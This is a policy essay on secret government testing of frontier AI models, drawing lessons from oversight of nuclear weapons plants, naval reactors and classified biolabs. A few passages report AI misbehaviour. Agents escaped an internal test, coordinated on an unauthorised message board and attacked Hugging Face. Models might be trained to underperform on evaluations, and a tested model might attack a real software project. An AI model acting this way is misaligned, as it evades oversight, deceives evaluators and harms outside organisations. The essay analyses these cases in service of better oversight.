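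This would be a large step beyond the order, but the article does not name the models, say how many there were or identify the legal power officials used. "Rejected" might mean the government stopped a public release, or only that it asked a developer to fix something first. The June directive makes the first reading plausible. An informal system could also operate without technically breaking the order's rule against licensing, because a developer that gives in to pressure has not applied for a licence.

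VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

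In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking", and there is a good case for that view, because the government had months to prepare advice before hostile states knew where to look. But during those months, the people who run old encryption in hospitals and local governments didn't know they had a new reason to hurry. Officials also went beyond the June order by asking companies to stop a line of research, since the order's framework is about access to models before their release.

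The programme probably strengthens the fourth check, review inside government. The NSA has far more technical staff than CAISI, and the congressional intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general have the clearances to examine the agency's work. But the committees and inspector general would need to know that a model had been rejected before they could ask whether the decision was sound.

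### Does the test need to be secret?

Supporters of a classified benchmark can point out that, for any AI test, questions posted online tend to end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. A developer can also deliberately train a model to do well on the test, or to do badly if a high score would delay its release. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but doing so does not require classification. Evaluators outside government already keep their questions private while publishing their methods and scores. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers, who have the strongest motive to influence the score.

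Another worry is that the results could guide attackers. A report that a particular model was good at breaking into the control systems of water plants would suggest which model to use and what to attack. The risk depends on how detailed the report is and when it is published. Criminals can already test a public model themselves, and they would have to steal an unreleased one to use it, though a foreign intelligence service might learn from the report which model was worth stealing.

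Encryption is the most convincing example of why secrecy might be needed, because just knowing that an approach works could save a rival years of effort. Yet in December the companies and the government warned the public about the weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them. There is therefore a strong case for hiding how an attack works, but a weaker one for hiding how dangerous a model is.

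The government also defends the programme by citing its own knowledge. The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers and finds unpublished software flaws. It can test a model on one of those flaws and be fairly sure that the model has not memorised the answer. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly. This is probably true, but partly because the government has given CAISI so little money and cut CISA so deeply.

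People outside government can also do serious work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings within about six weeks, on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

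The NSA's special knowledge also comes with a conflict of interest, because the agency uses software flaws for spying as well as helping to fix them. For years it kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that its hackers were using. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and in April someone who had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw put it online. Many organisations had still not installed the fix in May, when attackers used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The case supports the claim that the NSA knows things outsiders don't, but it also casts doubt on the agency's ability to keep dangerous material secret and gives some reason to worry about a tester that might want to use what it finds.

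### Rules that only some companies have read

Protect Democracy argues that the secrecy favours the large AI companies that have read the framework. A newer company that has not seen it might finish training a model, announce a release date and only then learn that the framework covers it. A larger rival could have built the delay into its schedule. A month's delay is significant because the leading developers release models every few weeks or months.

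The trusted partners may have a similar advantage. A bank with early access can repair its systems first, while its competitors may not know such access exists. Independent programmers seem to have no way to become partners, though much of the world's software depends on code they maintain for free.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, since Allen describes it as covering certain models that are not openly released. An article by Mark MacCarthy, listed in a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026), argues that the government should review open-weight models as well. Advance testing is arguably more valuable for these, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But many of the developers are Chinese and would have little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, so the agency could test their models only after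 release.

The order also defines danger only in terms of cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was a mediocre hacker. Capability tests can also miss problems with a model's behaviour. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a cyber benchmark might have shown that OpenAI's agents could break into a company, but not necessarily that they would do so without being asked. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators working on this problem cannot find out whether the government tests for it. Officials may well be testing for more than the order requires. Gizmodo reports that CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally, but the public cannot know what they cover.

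Outsiders cannot check the results for mistakes either. Suppose that the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model solves 60 and the threshold is 65. If the tasks are a random sample of the skills that matter, the standard error is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

The model's true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. An independent statistician would see at once that the test cannot show whether the model belongs above or below the line. The NSA's excellent statisticians may see this too, but outsiders could not tell whether their superiors listened. A mistake could let a dangerous model through, or hold back a harmless one that hospitals could have used to protect themselves.

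A critic quoted in the same Protect Democracy declaration warns that a process built on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. This fear seems reasonable, because temporary arrangements often last and companies that know the rules have less reason to demand new ones. But the framework is only seven pages long, so Congress could replace it with a public law fairly easily if it wanted to.

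### How Britain publishes results from its tests

Like the American programme, Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that depends largely on developers' cooperation. It works with the intelligence services and keeps some of its findings private, but it has continued to publish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Readers could follow the trend without seeing the private test questions.

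Publication would be especially useful when a test goes wrong. Suppose a government body tested a model with internet access, and the model attacked a real software project instead of a practice one. If the body published a report of the failure, other evaluators could avoid the same mistake, for example by cutting off internet access. Researchers could look for explanations of the model's behaviour, and customers could decide whether to trust the model with their accounts. But even a body that publishes its ordinary results might prefer to withhold an embarrassing one.

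Britain's approach does not answer every argument for the American one. The institute cannot order a developer to withdraw a model, and a trend in average scores is less useful to an attacker than a list of unpatched flaws. But the NSA could publish trends and accounts of failed tests without revealing its test questions or giving outside evaluators security clearances. At present, if a model attacked a real software project during an NSA test, the project's programmers might discover the attack but never learn that the government was responsible for the test.

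## Safety oversight of nuclear weapons plants

The NSA tests frontier models for danger and can also use the software flaws those models find for spying. The agency that ran America's nuclear weapons plants had a similar conflict of interest for more than 40 years, because it needed the plutonium they made and also decided whether they were safe. Most of what happened inside the plants was secret, and they contaminated land and water in several states. The government expects the remaining cleanup to cost more than $500 billion. Secrecy and self-regulation do not always lead to poor safety, however. The Navy's reactor programme had both and has an excellent safety record.

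### One commission to make the weapons and police the plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on January 1, 1947. The commission owned the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and it set the safety rules for the companies it hired to run them. Its five commissioners had to deliver bombs on schedule and also decide how much radiation workers could receive. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission, but most of its members were keen for the programme to grow.

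The Act also created "restricted data", a category that covers almost everything about making nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. This information is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen produces it, and stays secret until the government decides to release it. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, though the author had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

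This secrecy also covered safety information. The amount of radioactive gas a plutonium plant releases from its chimney shows roughly how much plutonium it is making, so publishing the figures would have helped Soviet spies as well as local doctors.

In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors, and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it. Two years later a company applied to build a reactor near Detroit. The commission's own expert committee advised that there was not enough evidence the reactor would be safe at that site, but the commission approved construction and withheld the committee's letter from the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was injured.

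By the early 1970s many people doubted that the Atomic Energy Commission could fairly judge an industry it was promoting. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave oversight of civilian reactors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does not promote nuclear power. The weapons plants went to a new energy research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. From 1975 civilian reactors had an outside regulator, but a weapons plant handling tons of plutonium answered mostly to the agency that owned it. The Atomic Energy Act still describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator of the defense nuclear facilities" (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a presentation by a department official).

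### Rocky Flats and Hanford

Rocky Flats, about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. After a serious fire there in 1969, independent scientists tested the soil outside the plant's fence and found plutonium. Most of it had come from thousands of leaking waste drums, not from the fire. The plant's managers knew about the drums, but the neighbours had not known that plutonium was leaving the site.

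In 1986 an Energy Department official wrote in an internal memo that some of the waste facilities at the Rocky Flats plant were illegal, but the plant kept running. On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant, after getting inside by asking for a meeting about a possible terrorist threat. Production stopped later that year and never resumed. The department then reported about 62 pounds of plutonium in the ventilation ducts, enough for several bombs. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, including department officials, but prosecutors refused. The cleanup lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

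The agents could search the plant because ordinary pollution law applied to it, a point the Energy Department had long disputed. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled that hazardous waste law covered the department's Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge. In 1983 the department had admitted that Y-12 had lost track of about two million pounds of mercury, much of which had escaped into the ground and a nearby creek. It had kept the figures secret because the plant used mercury to make material for hydrogen bombs. In 1992 Congress also let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste rules.

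Hanford, in Washington state, produced plutonium from 1944 to 1987. By 1957 its plants had released more than 700,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, which settles on grass, gets into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. The Three Mile Island accident released about 15 curies of the same iodine. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies in an experiment called the Green Run, which helped the Air Force practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The Green Run accounted for about 1% of Hanford's iodine releases, and most of the rest came from routine production. Residents learned about these releases in 1986, when the Energy Department published about 19,000 pages of records under pressure from local campaigners and journalists.

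The effect on people's health is much less certain than the damage to the site. Researchers examined about 3,400 people who had been children near Hanford and found no link between their estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease. But they had to reconstruct the doses decades later, so they could have missed a small effect. Hanford has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, about a third of which have probably leaked. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes Hanford as the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere.

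### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

In late 1993 a New Mexico newspaper identified patients whom government-funded doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. Two months later President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which published its findings in October 1995. *The Human Radiation Experiments* (Faden, 1996), the book edition of the committee's report, reports nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most involved very low doses of radioactive tracers, which doctors use to follow a substance through the body. In some of the worst cases, doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, almost always without telling them what was in the syringe.

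The Atomic Energy Commission learned about the injections when it took over in 1947 and decided to keep them secret. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, concludes that the commission's reasons were evidently public relations and legal liability, not national security. A 1947 commission memo, printed in the Deseret News (1994), told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The committee also found cases outside hospitals. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the government did not give full details of 250 deliberate releases of radiation near Pueblo lands in New Mexico until 1994.

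In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson issued a memorandum requiring researchers to get consent for certain human experiments, but officials classified it. The secrecy made it harder for researchers to learn what they had to do, and patients could not know that the government had broken its own rule.

These documents do not prove that Cold War secrecy was mostly a cover for embarrassment. The Green Run concerned a real military secret, because the Soviet Union would have wanted to know how well American aircraft could detect its plants. The committee acknowledged that the line between protecting security and avoiding a bad public reaction could be unclear. But in the plutonium case officials recorded their reasons, which is rare, and an outsider could not have guessed them from the word "secret" on the file. The committee also doubted that newer environmental laws would prevent another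 Green Run, since secrecy can undermine public review. The Supreme Court's decision about the bunkers at West Loch somewhat supports that doubt.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Several investigations in the 1980s criticised the Energy Department's control of its plants. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems at the reactors that made weapons material. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had also shaken public trust. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) suggests that Congress may have recognised that an internal reviewer would trade off safety against production.

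Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The President appoints its five members, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. In 2025 the Board had about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 nuclear facilities at ten sites. Staff with the right security clearances can read classified information. Inspectors work permanently at five of the sites, including Hanford, and write weekly reports that the Board normally publishes.

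Congress gave the Board an advisory role and tried to make its advice hard to ignore. The Board can demand testimony and documents and require the Energy Secretary to report to it, even on classified matters. But it can't fine a contractor or close a plant, and under the current text of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, nothing it does can delay the construction of a weapons facility.

When the Board finds a serious problem, it sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and then publishes the final version, leaving out anything classified. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code (2017) gives the Secretary 45 days after publication to publicly accept or reject the recommendation, though the Board can allow another 45. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can repeat or revise it, and the Secretary must then send Congress a final decision with reasons. If the danger is imminent or severe, the President decides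 instead. The Secretary can refuse to fix a problem, but normally has to explain the refusal to the public.

The Board's oversight has often worked. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at a Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to dangerous doses of radiation. The Energy Department accepted the Board's recommendation, and the laboratory removed tons of combustible material. In 2024 the Board found that Los Alamos had not analysed what would happen if a truck carrying radioactive material went off a steep cliff. A well-informed outsider might notice problems like these when a busy plant overlooks them.

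The Board has also had failures. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico, exposed about 20 workers to small amounts of radiation and closed the store for nearly three years. In 2018 outside reviewers blamed quarrels among the Board's members for poor morale and weak performance. The Energy Department later rejected a Board recommendation about a Savannah River plant that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons. The department still had to report each year on improvements there but missed the April 2026 deadline.

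It is hard to say how much safer the Board has made the plants, because at about the same time the Cold War ended, production fell sharply, and states gained more power over pollution. But the Board has at least shown that an overseer can review secret plants for decades and publish much of what it finds.

### Disputes over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department replaced its manual on working with the Board with Order 140.1. The deputy secretary argued that the old manual had blurred the difference between the department, which was responsible for safety, and the Board, which only gave advice. Board staff soon had trouble getting into meetings. A Board member complained that officials at one site had turned staff away "two times in a row" (Leone, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*, 2019). GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order contained restrictions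 that were not in the law.

Congress had already responded in December 2019 by changing the Board's right of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". It allowed the Secretary to withhold information only from people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their work. It also required the Board to tell Congress every six months about any written request for information that the Secretary had denied. The department replaced the order in 2020 and signed an agreement with the Board in 2022 on how they would work together.

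In July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no denials of access to report to Congress for the previous six months. A year later, the Board (2026) reported eight and described its difficulties as the most significant in its history. For example, it could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. A fault in a tester could send stray current into a weapon. Officials had also approved permanent exemptions from basic safety rules for two projects at Pantex, but refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind them, saying the reviews were for internal use.

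Several refusals followed a March 2026 memo in which two senior department officials told staff at the sites not to give the Board draft safety rules, and to check with headquarters before answering any request that might exceed the Board's powers. The officials were right that the Board cannot give orders and does not oversee weapons design, but their case for withholding drafts is weaker. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out that since 2019 the law has forbidden it to publish the department's legally protected internal deliberations, which would make little sense if it could not see them. The law also entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its work. The Board's lawyer asked for a meeting about the memo in March, but the department's lawyers had not replied by the end of April.

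The dispute matters more because the department is rewriting many of its safety rules, including those for the new reactors that could power data centres. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories and plants and cancelled four others. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors helped write the changes and whether anyone checked their effect on safety. According to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), the Board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada in late November.

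The Board also has too few members to vote. It has lacked the required three-member quorum since early 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Patricia Lee became the only member that October, when Thomas Summers's term ended. The 2019 law that strengthened the Board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that after a year without a quorum, the Board would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice.

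Lee and the staff have kept working. Some department officials argued that they did not have to answer certain requests while the Board had no quorum, but Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on one. But in July 2026 the Board suspended publication of many routine site reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). The Arms Control Association criticised the White House in November for not nominating enough members. A president can therefore weaken the Board by leaving its seats empty, even though Congress has never voted to reduce its powers.

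### Why the Navy's reactors have a better record

The Board has no authority over the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. A joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, called Naval Reactors, designs them, trains their crews and enforces its own safety rules. The Navy has operated its reactors for a combined total of more than 7,000 years and says it has never had a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, killing 228 people, but surveys of the wrecks have found no significant release of radioactive material from their reactors.

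Much of this evidence comes from the Navy, which has an obvious interest in it. But a large release in a busy harbour would be hard to hide, because other agencies and foreign governments can test the water. The record is probably real, and people have offered several explanations for it.

Many credit the safety record of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded it and ran it for more than 30 years. Rickover interviewed officers personally, insisted on hearing bad news and expected engineers to report small faults before they became large ones. The law now gives the director an eight-year term, which is twice as long as a president's and long enough that directors have to deal with the results of their earlier decisions. The director's representatives at shipyards report directly to headquarters, so a shipyard manager who is behind schedule cannot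 easily overrule them. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA learn from how the programme separates safety from schedules.

It also helps that the Navy has built many reactors of the same basic type, tested important designs on land and changed them cautiously. Both sailors and admirals have strong reasons to care about safety, because the crew lives a short distance from the reactor and an accident could make foreign ports refuse American ships.

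Internal control did not prevent fatal accidents in other military reactor programmes. In 1961 an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The design allowed a worker to start a runaway reaction by lifting one control rod too far, and the rods had been sticking for months. The Soviet navy was at least as secretive as the American one, but it had several fatal reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people.

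Naval Reactors also gets some outside review. It asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review new reactor designs, although the advice is not binding, and government auditors examined its facilities in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies. Its standards can still slip, as in 2014, when the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on tests at a nuclear training site after another sailor reported them.

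### What carries over to AI compute

Of the problems at the weapons plants, the conflict of interest between production and safety applies most directly to AI. Plant managers had to meet production targets every month, while contamination could take years to appear and often harmed people who had no say. A defence agency that wants a model with few refusals is under similar pressure to accept its own favourable test results. The example of Naval Reactors suggests that an internal tester can resist this pressure if its head has a long term, its staff do not depend on the programme for promotion, and it can stop work. In 2025, however, the Pentagon halved the staff of its independent testing office.

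Congress could also create a board for classified AI, modelled on the Safety Board. Its cleared staff could test models on secret networks, publish the findings that are safe to release and require the Defense Secretary to respond to them. The recent disputes suggest improving on the Safety Board's design by letting a court settle arguments about access quickly, since the agency under review has reasons to interpret the law narrowly. They also suggest that board members should be able to stay until their successors arrive.

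The Board's procedure would be too slow for AI. Even if the Energy Secretary accepts a recommendation at once, the ordinary legal deadlines allow 30 days for comments on the draft, 45 for a formal response, 90 for a plan and a year to carry it out:

30 + 45 + 90 + 365 = 530 days

The plutonium building at Los Alamos opened in 1978 and is still in use, so a recommendation about its fire doors can remain useful for decades. Advice about how one AI model behaves may be obsolete before anyone acts on it, because the developer may have released several new models by then. A board overseeing AI would need to test each important version and warn its users within days or weeks.

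An inspector would also have less to see at a data centre than at a weapons plant. Plutonium stays in a building unless someone moves it or it leaks, and people nearby can sometimes detect leaked plutonium in the soil. A developer can copy a model to another data centre without leaving any trace outside the first one. Inspectors working permanently at Cedar Flat, the invented data centre, could check the locks and the cooling system but might miss a dangerous change to a model's training that engineers made from another city. They would need access to the model, its test results and the records of its use.

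In other ways, AI oversight starts from a better position than oversight of nuclear weapons plants did. Private companies build frontier models and can usually publish their own test results, whereas information about the weapons plants was secret by default. California and the EU already regulate many of these companies, and people who are harmed can sue them, although the state secrets privilege may keep some evidence out of court.

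Selling AI models widely exposes more people to their flaws but also makes outside testing easier. Most of the risk from a dangerous flaw in a plutonium plant falls on its workers and neighbours, while a flaw in a popular model can reach millions of people in a day. However, anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, whereas no outside scientist could buy a plutonium core to test. Outside evaluation is hardest when the government buys a model for secret use and nobody else can try it, because outsiders would have neither the model nor physical evidence like the contaminated soil at Rocky Flats to examine.

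AI developers would also have difficulty copying the Navy's example. The Navy's engineers know how much radiation is dangerous and can measure it, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model will deceive its users. The Navy could also run a new reactor on land for a year or more before sending the design to sea. If an AI developer waited that long, its competitors might release something better first.

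## Safety oversight of classified biological research

Civilian inspectors can order military laboratories that handle dangerous germs to stop work, as they did at the Army's main biological research institute in 2019, but they say little in public about what they find. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, by contrast, can publish warnings about a weapons plant but cannot close it. The inspectors check whether a laboratory handles its germs safely, but nobody outside the government has the power to check whether a secret project is really defensive.

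### Why outsiders struggle to tell defence from offence

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Countries may still keep the germs themselves, in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A team developing an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax and infect animals with it, often as a spray because soldiers would probably breathe it in, and a team developing an anthrax weapon would do much the same. Large-scale production might reveal a weapons programme, but early research needs only small amounts for either purpose.

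The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. In the 1980s, members agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, and they later added their defence programmes. Many countries do not send a report, and nobody verifies the reports that are sent. Observers must therefore infer a programme's purpose from what its government discloses. Even an honest government has reasons to withhold some research, since a study of which germs defeat its vaccines would help an attacker.

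Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and site visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Few countries had expected the United States to reject both the draft and the negotiations themselves, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002). Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the protocol would have made biodefence very hard.

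A new working group is discussing verification again, along with six other subjects, and is due to report to a conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had only five days of negotiation left after its August session. On December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

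### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In September 2001, weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* is the fullest short account.

The CIA ran a project called Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. It feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale and tried to obtain one. When that failed, it built its own model and tested how well the model scattered its contents. Intelligence officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working weapon would need.

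For Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It reportedly wanted to show how easily others could do the same, and to learn whether such a plant would give off signs that an intelligence agency could detect. Clarke said the plant made only harmless substitutes for biological agents.

Jefferson was a plan to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed. The United States had asked Russia for a sample and not received one, so the Pentagon intended to produce the strain itself and test the American vaccine against it. It had not done so when the press reported the plan.

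Clarke said that all this work had gone through consultations between agencies, legal reviews and briefings to Congress. The reviews of the anthrax plan were unfinished, but those completed had found that it complied with the treaty. Every reviewer belonged to the government whose conduct was in question, and other countries could not read their reasoning. The United States had also left Clear Vision out of its annual report to the treaty's other members, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*.

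The anthrax plan seems the easiest to defend, because testing a vaccine is clearly protective and needs little material. The bomb is harder to defend because the treaty's allowance for protective work applies to germs and toxins, while a separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The government could argue that its engineers had designed the model bomb to take measurements, but a critic could answer that they had copied a device whose only purpose was attack. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

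A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if it had seen another country doing such work. This is probably the strongest criticism, because it applies even if all three projects were legal. If a secret bomb model counts as defence when the United States builds one, other governments can say the same of theirs.

Very little happened as a result. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, said that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless someone has another reason to raise them. Classified work also seems to be a fairly small part of American biodefence. *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research* (Aftergood, 2007) quotes testimony by the security specialist Gerald Epstein that the classified share was much smaller than many people suspected, though he expected it to be among the most controversial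 parts.

Governments can open classified biological research to outside review without a new treaty. Since 1990, a committee of independent scientists has reviewed Canada's biological and chemical defence work and published annual reports on whether it is defensive and safe. Other countries still have to trust Canada's choice of scientists, but the reports give them more evidence than an official's assurance would.

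### The Federal Select Agent Program

Laboratory safety is easier to check than purpose, and Congress made civilian regulators with legal powers responsible for it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, that pose the most severe threat to people, animals and crops. At first the rules covered only shipments. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001, Congress extended the rules in 2002 to anyone who possesses or uses the listed agents. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

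A laboratory has to register before it can hold a listed agent. It tells the programme which agents it has and where it keeps them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records. The regulations apply to federal agencies as well as companies and universities, so an Army laboratory must also register. In 2018 there were 276 registered laboratories, according to GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018).

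If a violation creates an imminent danger, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend the whole laboratory's registration. The suspension is involuntary, according to the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. The laboratory must stop working with listed agents but can keep them in secure storage. If the laboratory is unwilling or unable to follow the rules, the programme can revoke its registration.

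These powers would have been of little use against the secret projects of 2001. The programme regulates listed agents, so a germ factory that made only harmless substitutes or a workshop that built an empty bomb would not have to register. If the Pentagon produced the modified anthrax today, inspectors could ask whether the laboratory contained it properly, but not whether the United States should have made it.

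Although the civilian regulators are independent of the Army, they also have a conflict of interest, because both agencies run laboratories that the programme oversees. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2016 report on laboratories that had failed to kill germs completely, found that the programme referred some of these incidents for investigation but did not refer two from 2014 at the CDC's parent department. In 2017 GAO again criticised the programme's lack of independent oversight, according to The Scientist.

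### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army now plans to lease land for a commercial data centre, used to supply killed anthrax spores to laboratories developing vaccines and detectors. Staff killed the spores with gamma radiation, tested a sample for live spores and issued a "death certificate" for each batch. On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment.

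The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) states that Dugway had certified 86 batches of anthrax as dead since 2004. After the company's discovery, Dugway's own laboratory retested the 33 that remained, using a new CDC method, and found live spores in 17. Nobody could check the other 53. In July the Pentagon counted 86 laboratories that had received live anthrax, and Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called it "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. The final count was 194 laboratories, in every American state and nine foreign countries. GAO counted 575 shipments.

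The Army concluded that the spores had not endangered the public, partly because there were so few of them. Small numbers of survivors are also easy to miss, because testing a sample uses it up. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten live spores survive in a batch and the laboratory tests a tenth of the liquid. The chance that the test misses all ten is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

About a third of such batches would pass. The Army's investigators also thought that damaged spores might have repaired themselves after the test, though scientists had barely studied such repair.

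Bad luck and weak science explain only part of what happened. The investigators also found a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, and evidence that some staff had manipulated the documents behind the death certificates. After earlier accidents, managers had blamed outsiders or played down the problem to their superiors. The investigators named twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable but said that no single failure had clearly caused the shipments. An outside investigator might have been harsher, though the Army published much that embarrassed it.

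Inspectors missed all this for more than a decade. They visited every two or three years, and laboratories prepared heavily for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with dangerous germs while the inspectors were there. The inspectors checked written procedures and the condition and cleanliness of the rooms, but did not review how staff produced the anthrax. The regulations made this mistake easier because they exempted dead anthrax and let the laboratory decide when its anthrax was dead.

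In August 2015, the Army's own investigators took samples at Dugway and found anthrax outside the sealed equipment that should have contained it. They told the CDC, which inspected the laboratory again, suspended the laboratory's anthrax work on August 28 and extended the suspension to all listed agents three days later. The Army team had the time and access to find the contamination, and the CDC had the power to act on it without the Army's approval.

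Three years later, in March 2018, the Pentagon had carried out 18 of the Army report's 35 recommendations and was still working on the rest. GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to measure whether the changes were making the laboratories safer.

### The shutdown at Fort Detrick

The Army's institute at Fort Detrick studies diseases such as Ebola and plague. It sterilised its waste water with steam until a flood disabled the steam plant in May 2018. It then switched to chemicals, which required changes to equipment and working practices throughout the laboratories.

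The CDC inspected the institute several times in 2019. Emails released by the CDC show that it planned a two-week visit in March with the Army's inspector general, and that the institute's staff helped arrange the schedule. After another inspection in June, the CDC ordered the institute to stop work on listed agents. The suspension began on July 18, according to Army Times (2019). Maryland Matters reports that the wastewater system did not meet the programme's standards, some workers had missed regular recertification training, and staff had failed to follow local procedures.

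The U.S. Army says that nobody found infectious material outside the containment areas and that employees and the public were never at risk. The CDC partly lifted the suspension in November. For months afterwards, Army leaders and the CDC both had to approve each set of studies, so a civilian agency helped decide which experiments a military laboratory could run. The institute returned to full operation in spring 2020.

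Fort Detrick is better evidence for civil inspection than Dugway. The regulator acted before anyone found a leak outside containment, despite the institute's importance to national defence. But the suspension came 14 months after the flood, and the institute kept working with dangerous germs for most of that time.

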